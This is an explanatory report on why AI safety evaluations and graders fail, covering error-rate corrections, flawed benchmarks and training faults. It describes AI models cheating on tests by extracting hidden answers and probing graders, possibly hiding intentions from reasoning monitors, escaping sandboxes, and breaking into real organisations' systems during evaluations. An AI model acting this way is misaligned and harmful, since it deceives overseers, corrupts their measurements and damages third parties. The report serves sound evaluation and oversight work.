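Suppose a grader with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98 flags 3 percent of replies:

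true rate = (0.03 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.01 / 0.78 ≈ 1.3%

Among 10,000 replies, about 128 would be harmful. The grader would flag 300 replies, including 103 of the harmful ones. The other 197 flags, almost two thirds, would be false alarms.

The correction works well when failures are common, but it breaks down when they are about as rare as false alarms. With the same observed rate of 3 percent and the same sensitivity, the answer depends almost entirely on the specificity:

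| Specificity | Corrected failure rate |
| --- | --- |
| 99 percent | 2.5 percent |
| 98 percent | 1.3 percent |
| 97 percent | 0 |
| 96 percent | −1.3 percent |

A failure rate can't be negative, so *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the formula in a study of scientific peer review, sets negative results to zero. A zero obtained this way means only that false alarms could explain all the flags, not that there were no failures.

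Specificity is also hard to measure precisely. With FAR.AI's 354 harmless replies, the 95 percent confidence interval for the false alarm rate is 1.1 to 4.4 percent. If that grader flagged 3 percent of replies in a new test, the corrected rate of harmful replies could be anywhere from 0 to about 2.5 percent. Measuring a false alarm rate of 2 percent to within 0.2 percentage points would take about 19,000 harmless replies with human labels.

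When flags are rare, it is usually easier to have people read all of them. In FAR.AI's random sample of 100 replies from GPT-5.5, the grader flagged two, and both were false alarms. But people also make mistakes when failures are rare. The first labellers had called five other replies in that sample harmful, and reviewers reversed all five labels. To find failures the grader missed, evaluators also need to check a random sample of the replies it passed.

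Another method starts from human labels on replies from the model under test. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes a version called PPI++:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (grader's rate in the full test − grader's rate in the sample)

Evaluators choose the factor λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. For example, people might find 1.5 percent of a sample harmful, while the grader flags 3.4 percent of that sample and 3.0 percent of the full test. If λ is 0.5, the estimate is 1.5 + 0.5 × (3.0 − 3.4) = 1.3 percent. This method requires new labels for every model. Evaluators can instead use the Rogan–Gladen formula with the sensitivity and specificity from an earlier check, but only if the grader makes errors at the same rates on the new model's replies.

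The Rogan–Gladen formula also becomes unstable if the grader is hardly better than chance. With a sensitivity of 0.55 and a specificity of 0.53, the denominator is only 0.08, so an error of one percentage point in the observed rate shifts the estimate by 12.5 points.

### How four judges did on jailbreak replies

Some published safety judges may be about that weak on difficult cases. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four of them, all from 2024: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, LlamaGuard-3 and the HarmBench benchmark's own classifier. The researchers tried to get four open models to answer 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, using five methods that ranged from simply asking to automated jailbreaks. Most attempts end in an obvious refusal, so they first ran another automated judge, StrongREJECT, and had people label only the replies it flagged.

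People labelled 6,642 of the replies that StrongREJECT had flagged as harmful and rated only 1,437 of them harmful, so 78 percent of the flags in this sample were false alarms. The researchers then selected 2,746 replies, half harmful and half harmless, and compared the four judges' verdicts with the human labels. On average, the judges were right only slightly more than half the time. Moving the threshold for a flag didn't help much. For replies from Llama-3.1-8B, JailJudge's AUC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

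The errors also varied with the tested model. When the attacker made its request directly, the HarmBench classifier correctly judged 45 percent of the replies from Llama-3.1-8B and 58 percent of those from a larger Gemma model. A correction based on one model could therefore worsen the estimate for the other. Using several judges didn't solve the problem, because they were sometimes almost unanimous and still wrong.

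False alarms particularly inflate the reported success rates of attacks that make many attempts. One method in the study, Best-of-N, sends up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of a request and counts as successful if the judge flags any reply. With a false alarm rate of 1 percent, 100 harmless replies have a 63 percent chance of producing at least one flag. In one comparison of attacks, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

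These results don't mean that the judges are near chance on ordinary traffic, because the sample left out refusals that any judge would recognise and kept replies that had already confused one judge or were really harmful. The results also don't cover harmful replies that StrongREJECT missed. But difficult replies like those in the sample largely determine a jailbreak's reported success, so good agreement with people on an easier sample is little reassurance.

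### AISI's framework for judging graders

A measure like kappa shows how much a grader disagrees with people, but not why. Two graders can have the same kappa even if one makes random mistakes and the other scores long replies too highly. Random mistakes make a difference between two models harder to detect, whereas a preference for length can make the worse model score higher if it writes more.

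Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, set out AISI's method for separating such causes. They use generalised linear models, a family of statistical models that relate an outcome to a weighted sum of possible influences. For grades from 1 to 10, a simple version looks like this:

underlying score = β₀ + β₁ × grader + β₂ × model + β₃ × (grader × model)

The method also estimates cutpoints that divide the underlying score into the ten grades. β₁ measures whether the automated grader is stricter or more lenient than a person, and β₂ measures which of two models answers better. β₃ measures whether the grader favours one model more than a person would, for example because the grader is that same model. Researchers can add terms for the length of a reply or for individual questions. The analysis is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each effect.

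In the paper's worked example, a researcher grades 100 replies and has an automated grader score the same ones. The range for β₁ lies entirely below zero, so the automated grader is systematically stricter. She can rewrite its instructions or keep it as it is and allow for the difference. If the whole range covered only differences she considered too small to matter, she could treat the two graders as equivalent. From the same analysis, she can see which model did better, so checking the grader doesn't require a separate study.

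Dubois and colleagues used simulated data in their examples, which show how the method works but not how biased real graders are. The method finds only the biases that researchers include in the equation, and it compares the grader's scores with human scores, which may be wrong.

### Five faults in the scoring pipeline

A sound grader can still produce a wrong result if the code around it is faulty. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, looked for such faults in their own work, an audit of five safety benchmarks. The audit edits the questions in a benchmark and checks how the scores respond. A change of format should leave the scores alone, while a change that reverses the correct answer should move them. Li and colleagues ran it on two open models, Qwen and Mistral, with 200 questions from each benchmark. They describe five kinds of fault, none of which a reader could see in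 the final numbers:

- **Edits that never arrive.** One edit changed the labels of the answer options, but the scoring code built its own prompt and ignored the change. On two benchmarks, this edit did nothing in 100 percent of cases, so the models would have looked perfectly stable.
- **Misread answers.** A program that searched Qwen's text for its answers could read only 44 percent of them on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, and counted the rest as wrong. Edits that changed the model's writing style also changed how many answers the program could read.
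- **Scoring that departs from the benchmark's method.** CrowS-Pairs tests whether a model prefers stereotyped sentences. The code treated the stereotyped sentence as the correct answer, so Mistral's score of 0.99 looked like excellent fairness when it meant an almost total preference for stereotypes.
- **Broken pairs in the error calculation.** The audit should compare each question with its own edited version. An earlier version of the code resampled the two groups separately, and one estimate of 9.5 had a confidence interval 26.4 wide. Li and colleagues have no direct comparison with a corrected calculation, so this example is weaker than the others.
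- **A measure that doesn't fit the benchmark.** In BBQ, a test of social bias, a fair model should give the same answer when a question mentions a different social group. Qwen's answers didn't change at all. The audit's main measure rewards change, so it couldn't distinguish a fair model from a broken benchmark.

Li and colleagues introduced another scoring error while fixing the first. Their new code for ToxiGen, a test of recognising hateful text, considered only the 50 most likely next words or word parts. The two possible answers were usually not among them, so the code defaulted to the more common answer, which made format changes appear to have no effect. The researchers noticed the error only when they inspected the underlying probabilities.

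They then assessed the ten pairs of benchmark and model against six checks. Three pairs were ineligible because the edits or the measure didn't suit the benchmark, three used scoring methods that nobody had validated, and two failed a numerical check. The remaining two passed every check that was in place, but the researchers classed them as exploratory. None of the ten could be confirmed, because a pair had to pass all six checks and two of those existed only as proposals. So *Auditing the Audit*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, offers no evidence that the five benchmarks are invalid. It does show that the faults happen in practice, although the evidence comes from only one team's code.

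Other researchers have found similar problems. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) checked its own audit of image-and-text benchmarks for the same five faults. It also reports that a bug had copied official answers into the models' answers, reducing the number of detected conflicts from 134 to 12. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) inspected each of eight cybersecurity benchmarks for 15 possible faults. Whenever the researchers could isolate a fault, they changed that part of the pipeline and measured the effect on the score.

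### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

Even when every program works as intended, the result can depend on a scoring rule. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50 percent time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. METR found that Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests would check.

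The estimate depended on what METR did with those runs:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count it as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The rule for scoring cheating can change the results a lot. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three properly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30 percent if cheating counts as failure, 70 percent if it counts as success, and 50 percent if those runs are excluded. The time horizon depends on where the success rate falls to 50 percent, so the long tasks are especially important. Excluding the cheating runs left METR with no data for several long tasks, which is why the interval was so wide.

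Counting cheating as failure makes sense when the question is whether a model does tasks as instructed. In a safety assessment, it may understate the model's ability, because a model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task properly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the tasks take people between a few minutes and a day, so 270 hours is far longer than any task in the test.

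All three figures also depend on how much cheating METR detected. Under the standard rule, an undetected cheat counts as a success, so a better detector would lower the score. METR still concluded that Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which came from OpenAI.

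### What reading transcripts adds

METR could compare these rules only because it could tell which runs had involved cheating. Without a detailed record of each run, many of the cheating runs would have looked like ordinary successes. A failure can be just as ambiguous, because the agent may have lacked the skill, refused the task, run out of budget or been given an impossible task.

METR, which had access to Sol's unedited chain of thought, also saw the model reasoning about the evaluation environment. Evaluators who read replies next to their grades will often notice that a grader misapplies its instructions, long before they have enough labels to estimate the grader's sensitivity.

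Reading transcripts is difficult because there is so much text. AISI's *Science of Evaluations* series covered transcript analysis in October 2025, and the institute has since published a step-by-step procedure for its analysis tool, Inspect Scout. In October 2026, AISI added Transect, which helps evaluators follow an agent's work, find the parts that deserve a closer look and check their interpretation against the transcript. A language model that reads transcripts is another grader, so evaluators need to find out how much it misses, as AISI did with its monitor for cheating.

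Evaluators who can't read everything should include a random sample of both successes and failures in what they read. If they read 60 random successes and find no cheating, up to 5 percent of the successes could still involve it. Reading only surprising results can bias the scores. For example, a developer that checks every failed safeguard test for grading errors but accepts the passes unread will correct false alarms but miss every false pass.

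## How a flawed test survives repeated use and revision

A false alarm usually gets attention quickly because it holds up a release and somebody has to explain it, whereas a false pass holds up nothing. Over years of use, people therefore tend to fix the flaws in a test that cause false alarms and leave the ones that cause false passes.

Suppose the software that runs the 500 requests in the running example cuts off each reply after 200 words to save money. The dangerous details usually come later, so the grader sees only a harmless introduction and marks the reply as safe. The classifier passes, and nobody has a reason to look for a bug. If the software instead crashed on long replies and recorded every crash as a failure, the engineers would find the bug on the first day.

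The flaw then carries over into later versions of the test. When the specialists write 500 new requests, the engineers run them with the same software, because it has never caused trouble and replacing it would take weeks. They may keep the old grader too.

Repairing a flawed test means that new scores can't be compared directly with earlier ones. If last year's classifier let through 0.4 percent of requests under the old test software, and this year's lets through 1.6 percent under the repaired version, the two figures don't show which classifier is better. A team that has published a chart of steady improvement therefore has a reason not to repair the test.

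Checking a revised test against earlier results can favour a revision that keeps the old test's flaw. Suppose the old test passed eight of ten classifiers, and two of those eight were defective. A revision that keeps the flaw will match all ten earlier results. A corrected test will fail the two defective classifiers and match only eight of the results, so an engineer who trusts the earlier results will conclude that the corrected test has a bug.

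### Why a second pass may add nothing

With the figures from the first section (10 percent of classifiers defective, 60 percent detection, 5 percent false alarms), one pass lowers the chance of a defect to about 4.5 percent. How much a second pass lowers it further depends on why the first test missed what it missed. If the two tests make their errors independently, a defective classifier passes both with probability 0.4 × 0.4:

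P(defect | two passes) = (0.10 × 0.4²) / (0.10 × 0.4² + 0.90 × 0.95²) = 0.016 / 0.828 ≈ 1.9%

If both tests have the same blind spot, a defective classifier that passes the first is certain to pass the second:

P(defect | two passes) = (0.10 × 0.4) / (0.10 × 0.4 + 0.90 × 0.95²) = 0.040 / 0.852 ≈ 4.7%

| Passes in a row | Chance of a defect, independent errors | Chance of a defect, same blind spot |
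| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.5 percent | 4.5 percent |
| 2 | 1.9 percent | 4.7 percent |
| 10 | 0.002 percent | 6.9 percent |

In the last column, the chance that a classifier is defective rises with every pass. Defective classifiers in the test's blind spot always pass, while each round fails 5 percent of the sound ones by accident. The defective ones therefore make up a growing share of those with a perfect record. The rise is small and depends on the false alarms being random, but a developer who cites ten clean results in a row may have no more evidence that the classifier is sound than after the first.

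### Test coverage and the time a fault stays hidden

The same problem affects how long faults last. An earlier section showed that a fault stays hidden for T/2 on average when a perfect test runs at intervals of T. Now let c be the test's coverage, the share of faults that it can detect at all. The test always catches these faults and never catches the others, which stay hidden until a deeper review that takes place every L months. Weighting the two groups by their shares gives:

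average hidden time = cT/2 + (1 − c)L/2

If a monthly test can detect 90 percent of faults and a deep review every two years finds the rest, a fault goes undetected for an average of 0.45 + 1.2 = 1.65 months. The 10 percent of faults that the test can't detect account for almost three quarters of that total.

| Change | Average time hidden |
| --- | --- |
| None (T = 1, L = 24, c = 0.9) | 1.65 months |
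| Test twice a month | 1.43 months |
| Raise coverage to 95 percent | 1.08 months |
| Hold the deep review every year | 1.05 months |

Even continuous testing with the same coverage would leave the average at 1.2 months. If each monthly test instead had an independent 90 percent chance of catching each fault, the average would be 0.6 months. The average therefore depends heavily on whether the test misses the same 10 percent of faults every time or a different 10 percent.

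The formula comes from industrial safety, where engineers run periodic "proof tests" on equipment such as emergency shutdown valves. A valve that stands open for years may be stuck without anyone knowing. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, a set of lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, calculate the average probability that such a device fails when somebody needs it:

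average probability of failure ≈ c × λ × T/2 + (1 − c) × λ × L/2

Here λ is the rate at which dangerous hidden faults arise, and L is the time between complete overhauls. Dividing by λ gives the average hidden time per fault. In one of their examples, λ is one fault per million hours, the test runs once a year with 80 percent coverage, and the overhaul is every ten years. The formula gives a 1.2 percent chance that the device fails on demand, compared with 0.4 percent for a perfect yearly test.

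Proof tests miss faults for reasons that also apply to AI. SINTEF's *PDS Method Handbook* (2010), from a Norwegian research institute, describes a gas detector that engineers test by feeding gas through a special port. The detector passes even if dirt has blocked the main ports, through which gas from a real leak would enter. Similarly, tests of Anthropic's public product could not show that its biological classifiers were missing on the contractors' platforms. *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, guidance for inspectors from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, adds that some components cannot be tested without destroying them and others can be tested only while the plant is shut down. It also warns that the calculations typically assume that a proof test reveals every dangerous fault.

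The formula gives the wrong result if the value of c is wrong. If the true coverage in the first example were 80 percent instead of 90, the average hidden time would be 2.8 months. Lundteigen and Rausand note in *Testing and Maintenance* that manufacturers may suggest a coverage figure for their equipment, but users may need to verify it against the actual test conditions. AI developers rarely have even a manufacturer's figure. The formula also assumes that faults arise at random times. A fault that the test can't detect and that has existed since the last deep review stays hidden for all of L, rather than for half of L on average, as the formula assumes.

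### Three versions of a coding benchmark

SWE-bench tests whether models can fix problems in real software. It is a useful example because people have counted its defects over successive versions, although it doesn't test a safety measure. It still has some bearing on safety decisions, because OpenAI adopted it in its framework for tracking severe risks as one of several measures of whether a model can work autonomously.

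The original version appeared in 2023. Each task pairs a problem reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects with the project's code at that time. The model has to change the code without seeing the tests that will be used to grade it. Those tests come from the change that human programmers originally made to solve the problem. Some fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix, while the others check that nothing else has broken.

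The programmers wrote their tests to check one particular solution, often after a long discussion that the model can't see. In one task, a user reports that a software library ignores a certain setting. The model's code must issue a warning with the exact wording the programmers agreed on in their discussion, so a model that solves the problem another way fails.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 software developers screened 1,699 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench. Three developers labelled each task, and one serious objection was enough to reject it. They flagged 61.1 percent of the tasks because the tests might reject valid solutions and 38.3 percent because the description was too vague. OpenAI rejected 68.3 percent of the tasks and built the new benchmark from 500 of the rest. GPT-4o's best score was 16 percent on the original benchmark and 33.2 percent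 on the new one.

Eighteen months later, progress on Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark, OpenAI took 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six engineers review each one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4 percent) had serious flaws. In 49 tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need, such as a specific function name that the description never mentioned. In 26, the tests checked for features that the description had left out. The other seven had various problems.

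All 82 tasks had passed three reviewers in 2024. One likely reason the reviewers missed the flaws is that it is hard to see that a test rejects a valid solution until somebody writes that solution. By 2026, OpenAI could examine 64 attempts at each task.

The audit covered only tasks that o3 often failed. Some of the other 362, which o3 usually solved, may have tests that accept incomplete fixes. The 2024 screening was also biased toward finding overly strict tests, because it asked the developers to rate whether tests rejected valid solutions but left any mention of easily cheated tests to an optional comment.

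The audit did find one reason to doubt the passes. The tasks come from public code that many companies train on. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce parts of some task descriptions or solutions from memory. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. Memorised solutions raise scores while overly strict tests lower them, so the total can look reasonable even as both errors grow.

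Which of the two errors is more dangerous depends on how people use the score. A test that rejects correct work is an annoyance to a developer comparing coding assistants. But when people use the test to judge whether a model is capable enough to be dangerous, the same flaw can lower a dangerous model's score and make it look safe.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the company Scale AI with 731 public tasks in several programming languages. Others also switched, including the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, which announced in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that it would use Pro on its public dashboard because it gave a clearer signal of advanced coding ability. But Pro, like Verified, took its tasks from the history of software projects.

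One day after OpenAI's recommendation, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warned about this. A commenter there later said he had audited the whole set and found that 15 to 24 percent of the tasks were unsolvable. He had reported this to the benchmark's maintainers and received no reply.

In the following months OpenAI ran its own audit, described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. AI agents then investigated these, with a researcher making the final judgement, and found 200 broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken. OpenAI now estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken and has retracted its recommendation.

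| Version | Tasks OpenAI examined | Tasks with serious flaws |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench | 1,699, chosen at random | 68.3 percent rejected |
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500, chosen because o3 often failed them | 82 (16.4 percent of all 500) |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 by automated filter, 286 of them in depth | 200 or 249 (27.4 or 34.1 percent of all 731) |

These percentages are not directly comparable. The first is probably too high, since one objection out of three was enough to reject a task. The second is a minimum, because nobody reviewed the other 362 tasks. The third depends on how many broken tasks the filter missed among the 445 it didn't flag.

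This time the auditors also looked for tests that were too lenient. The engineers judged this to be the main problem in 9.4 percent of the tasks, compared with 4.1 percent for the AI agents. The scores should have raised suspicion earlier. In eight months, the best pass rate on Pro rose from 23.3 percent to 80.3 percent, or 587 of the 731 tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so the best model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Lenient tests could explain some of these passes, but the agents judged them to be the main problem in only about 30 tasks. Other passes may have come from memory, lucky guesses or cheating. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

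Each revision removed or replaced individual tasks, but all three versions relied on the same method that had produced the bad ones. OpenAI now hopes that experienced developers will write new tasks specifically for testing models.

### Accidental grading of chains of thought

The second case is a training fault that can make later safety tests less reliable. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Developers often try to hide the model's chain of thought from the grader. If the grader sees it, a model that writes "I'll cheat here" and then cheats may lose points for the sentence and learn to omit it while still cheating. People who later read its chain of thought for signs of cheating would find none.

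In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had exposed chains of thought to the scoring code in about 8 percent of the reinforcement-learning attempts used to train Mythos Preview. The affected tasks were operating a computer through its screen, office work, and some science and engineering problems. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so it must have existed before Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, and it lasted through the training of at least three models.

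Anthropic's process for checking training tasks in advance had found many problems, which the company fixed, but the company had never measured how many the process missed. The error also caused no visible trouble, since training ran normally with or without it. Anthropic doesn't know how much the error changed the way Mythos Preview reasons, but thinks it plausibly affected the model's ability to keep secrets or to reason without writing its thoughts down.

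The scoring code sometimes included preference models, which judge a whole response and could easily have marked down an admission of cheating. On many of the tasks, though, the error may have done little harm, because a program that checks, for example, whether a spreadsheet is correct does not evaluate the model's reasoning.

Anthropic had made the same kind of error before. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT is short for chain of thought) points to an earlier case in the training of Opus 4.6, which affected less than 0.01 percent of attempts, mostly near the end. Redwood, an AI safety organisation, argues that Anthropic should have changed its development process after that first discovery. It suggests that reading 100 random examples of what the scoring code received would probably have exposed the later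 error, which affected 8 percent of attempts. The chance that all 100 would look fine is only about 1 in 4,000, provided that the reader knows what to look for. The same check would have had less than a 1 percent chance of revealing the earlier error.

Redwood also proposes changing only the chain of thought in finished attempts and checking whether the score changes. This test works at any scale and would expose the fault even if the configuration files looked correct.

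In the same essay, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of training. OpenAI then built a system that automatically detects graders with access to chains of thought, and ran it on records of past training. It found the same kind of mistake in the training of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. Nobody had noticed the mistake during their training or release, and outsiders had taken the lack of reported problems as a good sign.

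OpenAI investigated and concluded that the effect on its models was probably small. It asked Redwood Research to comment on a draft, which led to Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* (RL is reinforcement learning). Redwood mostly agreed with the analysis and estimated that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80 percent of the extra concern Redwood would otherwise have had about deploying these models.

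Part of that evidence came from comparing graders that could see the chain of thought with graders that couldn't. The two kinds agreed about as often as two graders without access did when their instructions differed slightly. OpenAI also trained models on graded reasoning in experiments and found no substantial change in the properties it measured. All but one of these experiments involved more affected samples than any of the released models did.

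Redwood Research accepted that this rules out a large effect but argued that a small one could still matter. If two graders with slightly different instructions disagree 3 percent of the time, the comparison could not detect that access to the reasoning had changed 1 percent of the scores. Redwood also worked out roughly how much training such an effect could amount to. It assumed a training run of ten trillion tokens (words or parts of words), of which 1.5 percent was affected:

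10,000 billion × 1.5% × 1% = 1.5 billion tokens

Even a 1 percent effect might be equivalent to training directly on 1.5 billion tokens of chain of thought, plausibly more than in almost any published research on the question. OpenAI's experiments partly address this concern, but they measured properties such as how confident the reasoning sounds, not whether a model stops mentioning goals that its developer would object to. Redwood puts the probability that the mistake taught the models to leave out such goals at perhaps 3 percent.

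Redwood could not properly assess the evidence until OpenAI added information missing from the first draft, and some of OpenAI's claims still rest on unpublished data. Redwood says the evidence would not convince a reader who assumed the worst about OpenAI.

Correcting the grader may not remove the effect, because companies train some new models partly on text from older ones. If an older model learned to leave certain thoughts unwritten, a newer one can learn to do the same even if no grader saw the newer model's reasoning. Redwood also warns against focusing too much on this one mistake, since training a model only on its final answers can change its written reasoning too.

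### Anthropic's freeze of April 2026

By the spring of 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than its staff could check them. An environment is a set of tasks and the code that scores them, so it can have the same flaws as a test. Some environments rewarded cheating, and others contained tasks that no model could solve. An automated system reviewed all of them before and during training, but a person had to decide what to do about each problem it flagged, and the backlog was growing.

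In April, Anthropic froze all changes to the environments in use for its main models for about a month. It rebuilt the underlying software and wrote a specification that every environment has to meet. Repaired environments had to be recertified before returning to training. Anthropic flagged more than 10 percent of the environments for problems such as cheating, broken tasks and misconfiguration. Those environments had all been in use despite the automated review. In terms of the coverage formula, the freeze was a deep review that found faults the routine checks had missed or nobody had dealt with.

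Anthropic also found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, leaving flawed environments in training for longer. If a monitor flags 90 percent of flawed environments and reviewers wrongly dismiss one in five of those flags, the whole process catches only 0.9 × 0.8 = 72 percent, but a test of the monitor alone would still give 90 percent. Reviewers who see many false alarms may start to expect them, so reducing false alarms can indirectly raise the detection rate. Anthropic is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag.

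Besides wasting computing time, the flawed environments can lead a model to behave dangerously. Anthropic later deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that rewarded or allowed cheating. In simulations, that model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems more than the company's released models did. Anthropic suspects that the remaining flaws contributed to the incidents it disclosed that summer, when its models broke into real computer systems during tests.

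### Changing a test without hiding its flaws

Each of these problems has a fairly simple remedy. The first is to number every version of the test procedure and report that number with every score. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* documents how the research organisation runs that benchmark, including the software each task runs in. For example, Epoch AI deletes the part of a project's change history that contains the human solution, so that models can't copy it. Readers can therefore judge whether the problem that led Artificial Analysis to drop Pro could have affected Epoch AI's scores.

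The second is a change log that gives a date, a reason and the expected effect on scores for each change. When Epoch AI moved to version 2.0.3 in March 2026, it recorded a change in how some OpenAI models receive their tools and said it didn't expect existing scores to change. Anyone can check such a prediction by rerunning a few models.

The reasons for changing a test matter because correcting only the failed results leaves the false passes in place, as it does with grading errors. Suppose the classifier fails with eight harmful replies to 500 requests. If the engineers delete four of those eight requests as harmless, it passes with four out of 496. All four deletions may be justified, but if the log shows that every deletion followed a failed test, reviewers can see the bias. The log should also include dismissed flags, so that when one dismissal proves wrong, reviewers can find the others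 that relied on the same reasoning.

A third remedy is to run the old and new versions of the test on the same systems. If the engineers in the opening example rerun last year's classifier with the repaired software and get 2.8 percent, compared with 1.6 percent for this year's, they know that the new classifier is better and that the old score was wrong. They should also read every reply on which the two versions of the test disagree, since either version could be at fault. Rerunning a few older systems makes a correction less disruptive, because the team can keep its record of progress.

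OpenAI made a comparison of this kind when it introduced Verified. GPT-4o scored higher on the new set than on the old one, and part of the increase may have come from easier tasks. To check whether that explained all of it, OpenAI compared results on the two sets among tasks of similar difficulty. Scores rose within the difficulty groups as well, as one would expect if the screening had removed impossible tasks.

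None of these steps will reveal a blind spot that the old and new versions share. To find one, a developer needs a second test that other people built independently. Industrial engineers face the same problem when they install two safety devices in case one fails. Rausand and Lundteigen's formula for such a pair includes a separate term for faults with a common cause, which disable both devices at once.

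The value of a second test can be calculated in a similar way. Suppose the second test is bound to repeat a quarter of the first test's misses for the same reason, and misses 40 percent of the rest. The chance of a defect after two passes is then about 2.6 percent, compared with 1.9 percent for fully independent tests and 4.7 percent for tests with the same blind spot. If the second test is bound to repeat half of the first test's misses, the chance is 3.3 percent.

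Having different people build the second test is not enough to make s small. A different team, Scale AI, built SWE-bench Pro, but they drew on the same kind of source as the earlier versions, so it reproduced many of their flaws. For the classifier, a second team should write its own requests without seeing the first set, use its own software and grader, and send the requests through the public product instead of the engineers' copy. If the two teams share even the software that cuts off replies after 200 words, both will probably report that the classifier works.

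## A test flaw found late: cyber tests left connected to the internet

Claude had internet access during some of Anthropic's cyber evaluations, although it was told in the prompts that it had none. The cause was a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that had built the test environments. The open connection caused no errors and the tests kept producing scores, so nobody noticed the flaw, which dated from January 2026 or earlier, until late July.

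In each test, Claude had to break into a simulated network and retrieve a flag. In seven runs it attacked real organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) groups these runs into four incidents, each with a different model:

| Model | What led it out of the exercise | Harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 (January) | It accidentally made its target unreachable, and the command for giving up didn't work | Entered an outsider's system, changed settings and read one person's personal information |
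| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | The fictional target shared its name with a real company | Downloaded user data and deleted a user account |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A document in the exercise mentioned a software package that didn't exist on the real public registry | Published a malicious package that ran on 15 outside systems, then used one security company's credentials to enter its database |
| Internal research model | The target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours | Broke into one company's system and downloaded files |

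Besides having an open connection, these tests gave the models no working way to give up. The early Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times. When Anthropic later replayed the internal model's run and let it end a broken task without penalty, the model gave up every time within four turns of finding its target gone. A working way to give up might therefore have prevented two of the four incidents.

Anthropic started looking on July 23, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. It stopped all its cyber evaluations that day and found three of the incidents the next day. On July 27 it notified Irregular and began contacting the three organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reports that the two organisations it had reached by then had not noticed the intrusions. So waiting for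 outside complaints would probably not have exposed the flaw.

A simple check could have found the flaw before the first run: trying to reach an outside address from every machine in the exercise. Checking only the machine the model started on would not have been enough, because the internal research model reached the internet through its target machines. Anthropic has acknowledged that it relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. In the spring it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, but it overlooked evaluations in that effort, especially those in third-party environments.

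### Searching the transcripts

Anthropic's search for incidents was also a test, and it missed one. The first scan covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have had internet access. To publish quickly, Anthropic relied on an AI agent for the search, and it missed a set of transcripts that also had internet access. Staff found these in August while gathering material for METR, and the fourth incident, from January, was among them. The missed transcripts were apparently outside the scanned set, in which case even a perfect reading of that set would not have revealed the incident.

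Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9 percent), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

Finding known cases again is a useful check. It shows that the search covered the right records and that both stages can recognise incidents like these. If it had missed one, Anthropic would have known that something was wrong. But four cases are too few to establish a high detection rate. If the search finds each incident independently with probability d, it finds all four with probability d⁴. Using the same 5 percent convention as the rule of three:

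d⁴ = 0.05

d ≈ 0.47

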